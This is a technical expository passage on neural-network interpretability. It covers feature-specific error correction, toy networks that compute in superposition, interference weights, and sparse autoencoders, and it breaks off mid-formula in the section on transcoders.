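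A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to describe each activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a long list. Under the error-correction account, if latents are the model's features, an artificial activation built from a realistic set of them should have a plateau. Heimersheim and Mendel predicted the same for real activations with a few latents added or removed. However, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that activations composed of latents lack the plateaus that real ones have. The latents may be poor approximations of the features, the combinations may have been unrealistic, or plateaus may have a cause other than error correction.

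### Does correction favour feature directions?

A network that computes in superposition has to suppress interference and still respond to features, so general robustness would not be enough. The network should suppress a disturbance along one feature's direction less than an equally large one spread over several. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this prediction in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

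They rotated activations at an early layer and measured the change at the second-to-last layer, because plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie in between. Each measurement was the median over 30 short pieces of web text. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which the change exceeds a threshold. They chose two directions, measured the maximum response to each, and set the threshold at half of the smaller one. They found the angle for each direction alone, then for mixtures of the two.

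Let s₁ and s₂ be the sines of the two single-direction angles, and c₁ and c₂ the components of a mixed disturbance that just breaks the plateau. They fitted the exponent p in

(c₁/s₁)^p + (c₂/s₂)^p = 1

If p is 2, only the overall size of the disturbance matters, once each direction is scaled by its sensitivity. If each feature had a fully independent threshold, p would be infinite. An equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions would then have to be 41 per cent larger than a disturbance along one direction alone to reach either threshold, because it puts only 71 per cent of its size into each direction. In general, the mixture has to be larger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

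The next table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. Contrastive directions are average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The MELBO method searches for directions with a large effect on later layers. The last column applies the formula above to the median.

| Directions | Mean p (95 per cent interval) | Median p | Extra size of an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
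| contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6 per cent |
| SAE latents | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1 per cent |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6 per cent |
| differences of random pairs | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3 per cent |
| random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3 per cent |
| principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5 per cent |

The differences of random pairs are the most demanding control because they are also averages of differences between real activations and lack only a shared concept. The contrastive result is clearly above this control, while the interval for MELBO overlaps it. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. Across the other models, layers and measures of change they tried, the mean for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63.

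It matters that p exceeds 2 because a response with p = 2 can favour at most as many independent directions as the layer has dimensions, which is too few if features outnumber dimensions. But the effect is small, since a mixture has to be only about 5 per cent larger than a pure direction, far less than the 41 per cent that independent thresholds would produce.

Part of the reason may be that the tested directions only approximate the model's features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked this in a two-layer toy network that removes noise from sparse inputs and has 1,024 neurons and four to 16 times as many features. Along the true feature directions, p was between 3 and 3.4. Along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones, p was between 2.3 and 2.6, about the same as in the language models. They put little weight on the exact values because the toy network uses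 a different nonlinearity and on/off features.

Plateaus could also reflect a robustness that models learn for other reasons. Or real activations may lie on a curved, lower-dimensional surface, and later layers may return slightly displaced activations to it without treating any fixed set of directions as features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider both possibilities, and argue that the difference between candidate features and controls still shows that the models treat candidate features preferentially. But preferential treatment doesn't require superposition, since a network with a separate neuron and threshold for every feature would also have an exponent above 2. A high exponent also isn't enough to identify a feature. In preliminary attempts to find features by maximizing the exponent p, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim obtained directions with high values that did not otherwise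 behave like features.

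## Whether small trained networks read this way

Most of the networks in the previous sections had weights chosen by hand. To test whether trained neurons read features the same way, researchers have trained small networks on tasks where they know every feature, then compared the learned weights with the hand-chosen ones. In most of these trained networks, the hidden neurons are the polysemantic units, and the outputs read them.

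### The absolute-value network

In an early experiment of this kind, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained a network to output the absolute value of each of its sparse inputs, which lay between −1 and 1. The network had one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and a ReLU on each output. If features don't share neurons, each absolute value takes two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). When inputs were often active, each hidden neuron responded to a single feature. As inputs became sparser, more of the neurons became polysemantic.

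Elhage and colleagues then examined the weights of one small network. Most of its neurons computed absolute values in the expected way, but some worked in pairs, with one neuron used for two features and the other correcting the resulting error. Suppose the shared neuron computes ReLU(2a − ½b), so it fires for positive a and for negative b. It passes half its activation to output a and twice its activation to output b.

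If b is −1, the neuron's activation is ½, so output b correctly receives 1 and output a receives ¼ instead of 0. If a is 1, the activation is 2, so output a correctly receives 1 but output b receives 4 instead of 0. The unequal weights keep the error in output a small but make the error in output b large.

The other neuron in the pair corrects output b. It also fires when a is positive, and it has a large negative weight on output b. If it contributes −6, the sum at output b is 4 − 6 = −2, which the output's ReLU turns into 0. Any inhibition at least as large as the interference would give the same result.

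If the second neuron did nothing else, the pair would save nothing, since the network could have used one neuron for a and the other for b. But the second neuron can also serve a third feature, c. In this example, with weights chosen by hand, each neuron inhibits the output that the other one wrongly excites:

N₁ = ReLU(2a − ½b) and N₂ = ReLU(2a − ½c)

output a = ReLU(¼N₁ + ¼N₂)

output b = ReLU(2N₁ − 3N₂)

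output c = ReLU(2N₂ − 3N₁)

| Input | N₁, N₂ | Sums at a, b, c | Outputs | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 2, 2 | 1, −2, −2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| b = −1 | ½, 0 | ⅛, 1, −1½ | ⅛, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| c = −1 | 0, ½ | ⅛, −1½, 1 | ⅛, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| a = 1, b = −1 | 2½, 2 | 1⅛, −1, −3½ | 1⅛, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

Two neurons now compute what would otherwise take three, with small errors when only one feature is active. When a and b are active together, the inhibition also removes the correct value of b. As in the four-unit code, sharing neurons works only if such combinations are rare.

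### The compressed-computation dispute

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun and colleagues presented a network that seemed to share neurons on a larger scale. Its 50 hidden ReLU neurons appeared to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. The team called this compressed computation and meant the network as a test case for methods that split a network's weights into simpler parts.

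They compared the trained network with one that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and outputs 0 for the other 50. An active input is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so outputting 0 gives a mean squared error of ⅙. Averaged over all 100 features, the error is 1/12, or about 0.083. When inputs were sparse, the trained network had a lower error than this and responded to all 100 features about equally.

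Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. Braun's network stores the inputs along 100 random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection carries the inputs past the hidden layer and adds them to its output. The directions aren't exactly perpendicular, so each output also receives a little of every other input, typically about 3 per cent. The hidden neurons can lower the error by cancelling these contributions. In effect, their target for output i is

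yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + the sum over all other inputs j of Mᵢⱼxⱼ

where the small numbers Mᵢⱼ come from the overlaps between directions. The sum is the mixing term. Nobody had intended it to be part of the task.

This form let Bhagat and colleagues change the mixing term without changing the 100 ReLU functions. If the network were computing in superposition, it should still have beaten the comparison after they set every Mᵢⱼ to zero, but on sparse inputs it didn't. When they replaced the original overlaps with random values, the advantage returned, and it grew as those values got larger, until their standard deviation reached about 0.03.

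The mixing term might still have helped only during training, by steering the network towards a good solution it would not otherwise find. To check this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with the mixing term, then continued training it without the term. Its error immediately went back to that of the comparison network.

The extra mixing term in the target makes the task easier because it makes some weighted combinations of inputs matter more than others, and 50 neurons can concentrate on those. The neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50 directions that the mixing term favours. Bhagat and colleagues also built weights from the mixing term alone, which outperformed the comparison network over a range of mixing strengths. But their error was still higher than the trained network's, so part of the trained network's method remains unexplained.

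### Changing the loss

A network trained on a clean version of the task, without the mixing term, still ignored half the features. Heimersheim, who co-wrote the paper by Bhagat and colleagues, then returned to the problem with Ferreira da Silva. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), they trained the network to minimize the fourth power of its errors instead of the square.

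Sharing neurons replaces a few large errors with many small ones. One error of 0.5 and 25 errors of 0.1 have the same total squared error, 0.25, but their fourth powers total 0.0625 and 0.0025 respectively. Training on fourth-power error therefore pushes a network much harder than training on squared error to handle every feature approximately instead of half of them perfectly.

The network had 100 inputs, 50 hidden ReLU neurons without biases, and 100 outputs that were plain weighted sums. Each input was active 2 per cent of the time, so two were active on average. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how evenly the network treated its features by dividing the standard deviation of the error across features by the mean error. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the rest have equal errors. Networks trained with squared error had a ratio of 0.999. Networks trained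 with the fourth power of the error had a ratio of 0.031, and the other exponents above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, gave similar results.

The learned weights closely resemble the hand-built codes. The encoder weights, which connect inputs to hidden neurons, fall into two separate groups, around 0.34 and −0.02. The large positive weights give each feature a codeword of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. Two codewords share about half a neuron on average, so most pairs share none or one.

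When one feature is active at strength 1, the five to seven neurons in its codeword receive about 0.34 each, and the others receive about −0.02, which the ReLU turns into 0. When the input is −1, the signs reverse. The codeword neurons then output 0 and the others receive only about 0.02 each, so the network's output is close to the correct value of 0.

The decoder, the matrix of weights from hidden neurons to outputs, reads each feature mainly from the neurons in that feature's codeword. It is almost proportional to the encoder's pseudoinverse, the matrix that comes closest to undoing the encoder. Replacing the trained decoder with a scaled pseudoinverse raised the error by only 15 per cent.

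Unlike in the cat neuron, no threshold follows this readout, so partial matches reach the output as small errors. The network limits these errors by shrinking all of its outputs, so that a feature at strength 1 gives about 0.81. Each feature shares a neuron with about 50 others. To see roughly why shrinking helps, suppose that an output of 1 would come with an error of 0.13 on each of those 50 outputs. Multiplying everything by 0.8 creates an error of 0.2 on the correct output but reduces the other 50 errors to about 0.10, and the sum of the errors' fourth powers falls by almost half.

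### The codeword swap

If a codeword identifies its feature, the output should depend mainly on which neurons are active, rather than on how active each one is. To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim recorded the activations that feature i produced on its codeword, placed those values on the neurons of feature j's codeword, and checked which output was largest. They did this for every pair of features with codewords of equal length, and the largest output was always feature j.

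The swap directly changes what the outputs receive, so it is stronger evidence than a resemblance between weights. But it covers only codewords of equal length and only one feature at a time, and it checks which output is largest, not whether its value is right.

To test how much of the network's performance the code accounts for, they also rebuilt the network from its codewords using only three numbers: one weight for neurons in a codeword, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the pseudoinverse decoder. They then replaced the learned codewords with designed ones of five neurons each.

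| Network | Error (fourth power) relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| trained network | 1.00 |
| designed codewords, equal load on every neuron, overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| learned codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| random codewords, overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| designed codewords, equal load on every neuron | 1.67 |
| random codewords | 1.90 |
| half the features exact, a constant offset for the rest | about 26 |
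| half the features exact, the rest ignored | about 28 |

A designed code with small overlaps does as well as the codewords that training found in the three-number version. Even a network with random codewords has a far lower error than one that ignores half the features.

The remaining 12 or 13 per cent comes from details that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim only partly understand. The large encoder weights differ, and making them equal increases the error. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation. But when the researchers fitted individual weights to a designed code in which every neuron has the same load, the weights varied almost as much. The trained decoder also differs slightly from a pseudoinverse, and full performance requires the learned encoder and decoder together.

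It is also unclear how far the result extends. A network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, whose inputs shared 500 dimensions, again spread its error evenly, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not check whether it used the same kind of code.

Borobia and colleagues, a separate group, found the same dependence on the loss when they trained 400 small networks on one family of tasks, varying the loss, the width, the number of features and their sparsity. The average squared interference under the best linear readout was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum with squared error, but within 0.02 per cent of it with fourth-power error. With fourth-power error, a weighted sum and a threshold could detect any feature when about four features were active at once in the narrowest networks and ten in the widest, even for the least favourable combination of strengths. With squared error, detection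 was not guaranteed even when only one feature was active.

These results make it hard to generalize from toy networks, because what a network learns depends on the loss. Training on one loss can fail to find a solution that shares neurons, even when such a solution exists and is accurate by another measure. Language models train on a different loss from either of these, so neither result directly predicts what they learn.

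### Binary codes for detection

The network above had to return each feature's strength. Gibson (2026), in *Neural networks learn Bloom filters*, trained a network to return only which features were present. Its input was a mixture of several tokens from a vocabulary much larger than the number of dimensions in the network, and each token had a random positive strength. The network had to give equal probability to every token in the mixture, whatever its strength, and none to the others.

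This network also learned binary codes. Each token had large input weights to a small, apparently random set of hidden neurons. Gibson compared this pattern with the pattern in those neurons' output weights, and the two matched perfectly.

Gibson's explanation is that the network approximates a Bloom filter, a compact way to store a set of items. Each item has a small group of bits, which may overlap with other items' groups, and adding an item turns on all of its bits. The filter counts an item as present if all of its bits are on. It never misses a stored item, but it gives a false alarm when other items have turned on all the bits of an absent one. The Willshaw network likewise has no misses but can give false alarms when its threshold is set to the highest possible score.

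To work this way, the network has to discard the strengths. A position in several active codewords initially has a much larger value than a position in one, and stronger tokens also contribute more. The hidden layer reduces these values to roughly a common level. A hidden neuron with a negative bias can do this by subtracting whatever exceeds that level. For example,

x − ReLU(x − 1)

turns both 1.5 and 3 into 1, and leaves 0 at 0. The output for each token then adds up the levelled values over its codeword, so tokens whose codewords are completely covered get the highest score.

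The errors support this explanation. On most inputs, the network gave almost all of the probability to the correct tokens. Occasionally it gave an absent token about the same probability as the present ones, and in the case that Gibson examined, the present tokens covered the absent token's entire codeword. Tokens with one uncovered neuron received much less probability. In Gibson's search over many random inputs, every incorrect token with a high probability had a fully covered codeword.

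Such false alarms quickly become rarer as the network gets wider. Suppose there are 50 neurons, each codeword uses five of them, and four tokens are present. On average, the tokens cover about 34 per cent of the neurons, so they cover all five neurons of a given absent token about once in 200 inputs. With 100 neurons and ten per codeword, they still cover about 34 per cent on average, but they cover all ten neurons of a given absent token only about once in 43,000 inputs.

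In this network, overlap between the codewords of the tokens present helps on any single input, because two overlapping codewords cover fewer neurons than two separate ones and so leave fewer absent tokens fully covered. In a network that returns strengths, the same overlap would make the readings less accurate.

Gibson's explanation is also incomplete. The positive weights vary in size, and summing the learned weights for each codeword predicts more variation between the present tokens than appears in the network's outputs. The gap between a full match and a match with one neuron missing is large enough to explain why false alarms are rare, but not why the correct tokens have nearly equal probabilities. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that the same properties of their network and Gibson's remain unexplained, including their uneven weights and their better performance than the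 designed versions.

### Dense codes for Universal AND

Training can also find solutions other than codewords with a few neurons. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas trained networks on Universal AND, the task of computing the conjunction of every pair of features at once. The standard network had 100 on/off features, three of them active on each input, and 1,000 hidden neurons. It had to output each conjunction as a separate weighted sum of these neurons. For any given pair, inputs with neither feature are by far the most common, so Newgas weighted the errors to make the cases with neither, one and both features count equally.

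In the hand-built construction, each neuron connects to a small share of the features. In the trained network, each neuron connects to every feature with one of only two weights, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent order.

To see how such neurons can compute a conjunction, take two features, x₁ and x₂, and sort the neurons into four groups by their weights for them. In group A both weights are 0.1. In group B₁ they are 0.1 and −0.25, in group B₂ they are −0.25 and 0.1, and in group C both are −0.25. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active features, the neurons in each group have these activations:

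| Group | Neither present | Only x₁ present | Only x₂ present | Both present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B₁ | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout: 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The readout subtracts partial matches, as the inhibited cat neuron does. If only x₂ is present, groups A and B₂ have equal activations and cancel. If both features are present, only group A fires. Group C never fires for either feature, but it is necessary for canceling the readout's bias when neither is present.

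The other 98 features add noise to every neuron, which the readout reduces by averaging. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, group A has about 560 members, each B group about 190, and group C about 60. Every neuron belongs to one of these four groups for every pair of features, so all 1,000 contribute to all 4,950 conjunctions. In the sparse construction, each neuron has less noise, but far fewer neurons contribute to each reading. Newgas's approximate calculation gives the dense code a smaller error when few enough features are active relative to the width. Training also used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours spreading a computation over many neurons.

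With more active features, the dense code broke down. When about ten or more of the 100 features were active, some networks, particularly narrow ones, learned to return about 0.4(x₁ + x₂), which isn't a conjunction. Others hardly changed the input weights from their random starting values and relied entirely on the readout.

A control experiment leaves it unclear how much the hidden layer learned, even when the code worked. Newgas froze the layer's weights at random values and trained only the readout, which followed a similar pattern. Two-valued weights lower the error only by a constant factor compared with random ones. The readout had a trainable weight from every hidden neuron to every pair, and those weights can pick out conjunctions from almost any sufficiently varied set of neurons. The experiment is therefore evidence that a combination can be read from many polysemantic neurons,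 but weaker evidence that training organizes the neurons for that purpose.

### Feature channels

Adler and colleagues examined networks that had to use conjunctions to answer a single yes-or-no question. In one example, 16 on/off features formed eight pairs, and the answer was yes if both features in any pair were on. The network had 16 hidden neurons and one output. They trained it on 30,000 inputs, each with two to six features on.

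They then sorted the learned weights by sign. In neurons with a positive weight to the output, the two members of a pair had almost identical input weights. The set of neurons with positive weights for both members is the pair's codeword, which Adler and colleagues call a feature channel. Inputs 3 and 11, for example, shared neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. All of these neurons had a negative bias, so one input alone was less likely to activate them.

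Neuron 4 belonged to the codewords of four pairs, so it also fired for some false combinations. For example, inputs 3 and 4 belong to different pairs, but both had positive weights on neurons 0 and 4. Together they pushed the output toward yes, though less strongly than inputs 3 and 11, which activated all six neurons of their codeword.

The network also used neurons with negative output weights. In these neurons, the two members of a pair tended to have opposite input weights, so they cancelled when both were present. When only one was present, the neuron could fire and count against a yes. For example, neuron 3 fired strongly for inputs 3 and 4, and its negative output weight offset the false evidence from neurons 0 and 4. Its activation was much smaller for inputs 3 and 11.

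Adler and colleagues recovered the pairs from the first-layer weights alone by matching each input with the one whose weights were closest in absolute value. This almost always recovered every pair when the training set was large enough for a network to answer new inputs correctly.

The network in this example had 16 neurons for eight conjunctions, enough for each conjunction to have its own neuron, so the example doesn't show that the network computed more functions than it had neurons. Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping codes because there are many more of them than codes with a separate neuron for each conjunction. They also trained networks with 16, 32 and 64 hidden neurons on groups of four inputs instead of pairs, increasing the number of groups. Errors began to appear when the number of groups reached the number of neurons. The test was demanding, because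 half of the training inputs had the answer no and these contained three of the four members of some group. Still, it gives little evidence that the networks could compute more functions than they had neurons.

Thresholds also became less consistent as the task grew, and a negative bias, though helpful, was not always necessary. With few groups, almost all neurons that voted for yes had a negative bias. Beyond about 15 to 20 groups, a growing share had a positive bias, regardless of layer size.

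### Two ways to recognize a name

A network can identify the right combination entirely by voting against wrong ones. The hand-built network for eight athletes' names adds the votes from the three neurons in an athlete's codeword. When researchers trained a network with six hidden neurons on the same task, only a couple of the neurons voted this way. Others formed pairs that voted against names that did not match.

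The subtractive method gives each first name a different score and gives the matching last name the opposite score. For example, Babe might score 1 and Ruth −1, Peyton 2 and Manning −2, and Michael 3 and Jordan −3. Two neurons receive the sum s of the two scores, and one computes ReLU(s) while the other computes ReLU(−s). The output is 0.5 minus the sum of the two activations, and a positive result means "famous".

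| Input | Sum s | ReLU(s) | ReLU(−s) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babe Ruth | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Peyton Manning | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Peyton Ruth | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Babe Jordan | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0 | 2 | −1.5 |

The two activations sum to the absolute value of s, by the same formula as in the absolute-value network. The scores of a true pair cancel exactly, and those of any other pair leave a remainder that activates one of the neurons.

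Two neurons are enough for any number of athletes, as long as no first or last name belongs to more than one of them. Shared names can cause errors. If the list includes Michael Jordan, Michael Phelps and DeAndre Jordan, then Michael and DeAndre must have the same score, and the network will also accept DeAndre Phelps. A longer list also requires more precise weights. With scores from 1 to 64, an error of 1 per cent in the largest score leaves a remainder of 0.64, which is enough to make the network reject a name on the list.

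Training can find this solution. Networks with only two hidden neurons learned it reliably when their scores started negative, and otherwise needed extra help to avoid getting stuck. These neurons used a variant of ReLU that lets a small part of negative values through. Random changes of about 10 per cent to all the weights made the networks less accurate, but further training restored a perfect solution.

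With eight athletes and the scores 1 to 8, each of the two neurons fires for 28 of the 56 mixed names. Each neuron responds to a single quantity, the mismatch between two scores, and the network doesn't use superposition to compute it. Someone who listed the names that make a neuron fire might mistakenly conclude that it is highly polysemantic and look for codewords.

The subtractive method also discards information that the additive one keeps. Both neurons output 0 for every true pair, so a later neuron can use them to detect that a name is famous but not to identify whose name it is. The next layer therefore couldn't use these two neurons to look up which sport the athlete played.

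## Working out from the weights what a neuron reads

Researchers chose the features in the small networks of the previous section. In a language model or an image classifier, they can see only activations and weights, so to find out what a downstream neuron reads, they have to convert its weights on units into weights on features.

### Feature-level weights

The conversion and its interpretation take four steps:

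1. Estimate each feature's direction.
2. Multiply each direction by the neuron's incoming weights, unit by unit, and add up the products.
3. Compare the results, and sums of them, with the neuron's threshold.
4. Check in real data which features occur together, because this determines which sums the neuron actually receives.

The second step gives the feature-level weight, also called a virtual weight. It follows from the formula for the activation vector, h = f₁d₁ + … + fₙdₙ. If w is the neuron's list of weights and b is its bias, the pre-activation is

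z = w·h + b = f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + fₙ(w·dₙ) + b

The feature-level weight w·dᵢ is how much z rises when the strength of feature i increases by 1. It sums the feature's effects on z through every unit the feature activates.

A single weight from a unit to a neuron therefore doesn't determine which features the neuron reads. In the four-unit code, the cat neuron's weight of 1 on unit A adds 1 to the feature-level weights of the cat, the car and the tree, because all three activate A. What the neuron reads depends on whether its other weights add to these contributions or cancel them.

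| Feature | Units it activates | Feature-level weight in A + B − 1 | Feature-level weight in A + B − C − D − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | A, B | 2 | 2 |
| car | A, C | 1 | 0 |
| tree | A, D | 1 | 0 |
| cup | B, C | 1 | 0 |
| boat | B, D | 1 | 0 |
| lamp | C, D | 0 | −2 |

In the neuron without inhibition, the four weights of 1 are interference weights. They exist only because each of the four features shares a unit with the cat, and they serve no function in a neuron that should detect cats. The bias keeps them from activating the neuron unless two such features occur together.

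With inhibition, these four weights are 0, but the lamp's −2 is an interference weight.

No set of unit weights avoids interference altogether. Because a cat with a lamp gives the same activations as a car with a boat or a tree with a cup, the two feature-level weights must add up to the same total in all three pairs. A neuron with a weight of 2 for the cat and 0 for everything else would have totals of 2, 0 and 0, which no unit weights can produce. The closest achievable feature-level weights, by squared error, are 4/3 for the cat, 1/3 for each of the four partial matches (car, boat, tree and cup) and −2/3 for the lamp.

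The weights alone also don't show which of them are interference. The list 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 with a bias of −1 would equally suit a neuron that should fire for a cat or for any two of the four features that share a unit with the cat feature. In that neuron, the four 1s would be functional. To tell the two cases apart, you need to know how often such pairs occur and what later neurons do with the output.

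### How interference weights clutter a circuit

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe the same problem for whole layers. If two layers both hold features in superposition, the many connections between features have to share a much smaller set of actual weights. They call this weight superposition, and they say their results are preliminary and that they have low confidence in them.

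Their simplest network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and expands them again:

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The correct output is a copy of the input, so each feature should connect only to itself. The feature-level weights are the entries of the 100-by-100 matrix U = WᵀW. Only 100 of them have a function, and the other 9,900 come from overlapping directions. Borobia and colleagues' lower bound for linear readouts implies that if each feature's weight to itself is 1, the average squared weight between different features is at least 0.04. The 99 interference weights into a typical output then have squares that sum to about 4 or more, compared with 1 for the functional weight.

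A circuit drawn from this network's weights would include thousands of connections between unrelated features. The connections are real, in that changing one feature changes the other's pre-activation. They may help to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. But they don't help the network perform its task, and removing them would typically leave its error unchanged or reduce it.

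Interference weights are sometimes too large to ignore. In the copying network, the functional weights mostly stand out, but in an earlier study of a one-layer language model, the two kinds overlapped in size for a feature that responds to base64 text, which encodes binary data as letters and digits. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap in a second toy network, which stored 128 features in 16 dimensions and computed a sparse set of random connections between them instead of copying them. They did not find a version that kept all the properties of the language model case once training had converged.

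Two possible definitions would separate interference weights from the others. Under the first, interference is the difference between the observed weights and the ideal weights the network would have if it didn't need to compress its features. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't increase the network's error. Both take a lot of computation to apply because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features have 10¹⁴ possible connections, and each would need to be optimized or tested.

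A partial check is to train a second network from a different random start. In the copying network, the functional weights were clearly positive in both versions, while the interference weights in one version were unrelated to those in the other. When retraining would take too much compute, Olah and colleagues tried four measures that need less: a weight's size, its average effect on the target feature, that average with large targets counted more, and how often the weight has any effect. These measures were better at finding the weights that matter most to the network's error than at finding every functional weight.

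### Interference weights in a trained language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) identified individual interference weights in a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The model had 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It represented each token with only 256 numbers, so the 4,096 direct weights from one token to its possible successors could not all take independent values.

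One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which the token "IN" precedes the final "E". The largest direct weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions" as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The network still gives "E" a high score because other paths through the network outweigh its effect.

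Turner and colleagues scored each weight on effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing the weight would change the predicted probabilities, and helpfulness is how much removing it would increase the prediction error. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When they ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "E" moved up to second place, and the top of the list consisted of plausible continuations in capital letters.

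In this case, the size of a weight was a poor guide to whether it was helpful, but this was not true in every case. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text were helpful, and they favoured the beginnings of Chinese characters. Effectiveness was a more reliable guide. In a sample from all parts of the network, the most effective weights were all helpful, while moderately effective weights included both helpful and harmful ones.

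Removing interference still left a large circuit. The network had about 331 million feature-level weights, more than 100 times its original number of parameters. Removing the least effective 70 per cent increased the prediction error by only about 0.01 nats (the final training error was about 3.3 nats), and removing 85 per cent increased it by 0.07, but the remaining 15 per cent is still about 50 million weights. Almost half the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, though many of their effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

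Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4 per cent of the weights account for 90 per cent of the total helpfulness. That is still about 8 million weights, and the estimate leaves out how weights interact when many are removed together. They suspect that better features would make the network look simpler, and that no way of ranking weights would help much with the features they used.

### Sparse autoencoders

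All of this depends on first estimating the feature directions. Researchers use three main kinds of tool, which differ in how they treat the network's nonlinearity. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the activations that a neuron receives and leaves the neuron as it is. A transcoder replaces a whole layer of neurons with new ones. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into parts but keeps the network's nonlinearities.

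An SAE approximates an activation vector as a constant vector c plus a sum of a few directions d̂ᵢ, each multiplied by the activation f̂ᵢ of its latent. To compute each f̂ᵢ, it applies a weighted sum, a bias and a ReLU to the activations. Training minimizes the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the latents' activations, which keeps most of them at zero. If e is the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reproduce, a neuron's pre-activation is

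z = f̂₁(w·d̂₁) + f̂₂(w·d̂₂) + … + (b + w·c) + w·e

The products w·d̂ᵢ are the estimated feature-level weights. The constant w·c shifts the threshold, so the features' contributions must sum to more than −(b + w·c) rather than −b. The last term is what the neuron reads from the error, which no latent describes.

The error e can be large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent in e. About 65 per cent of the latents in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

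An SAE can approximate activations well and still learn the wrong directions. In a 2026 test described by Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found only three of the 3,200 directions, even though a cosine similarity of 0.8 counted as a match. A third design found 99.9 per cent of them. When some features occurred much more often than others, as they probably do in real data, the designs found between 7 and 43 per cent.

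A feature-level weight can be distorted even when the estimated feature direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true one. If both directions have length 1, the estimate is 0.8 times the true direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular unit vector. A neuron that doesn't read the feature at all can therefore appear to read it with a weight of up to 0.6 times the length of the neuron's weight vector w.

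The sparsity penalty can also mix two features in a systematic way called absorption. Suppose a network has one direction for animals and a perpendicular one for cats, and a cat activates both. An SAE with a latent for each feature needs two active latents for every cat. The SAE can lower the penalty without losing accuracy by adding the animal direction to the cat latent's direction and keeping the animal latent inactive for cats.

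A neuron that reads only the animal direction, with a weight of 1, has correct feature-level weights of 1 for animals and 0 for cats, but the SAE's directions give 1 for both. The neuron therefore appears to read two separate things, cats and animals other than cats. Shi and colleagues report that Chanin and colleagues found absorption in SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B. A latent for words beginning with S did not activate on the word "short", and a latent for "short" supplied the information instead. Average absorption rates on this spelling task reached about 35 per cent, although the figure depends on several hand-chosen thresholds.

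SAEs also make it hard to trace a feature through a layer. One feature's effect on a feature in the next layer depends on which neurons between them are active, and this changes from input to input.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating a layer's computation. It receives the input of an MLP (a block of neurons in a transformer) and predicts its output with a larger set of sparse latents. Each latent j has reading weights uⱼ, a threshold and a direction along which it writes. An active latent i in an earlier layer adds

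f̂ᵢ(d̂ᵢ·uⱼ)

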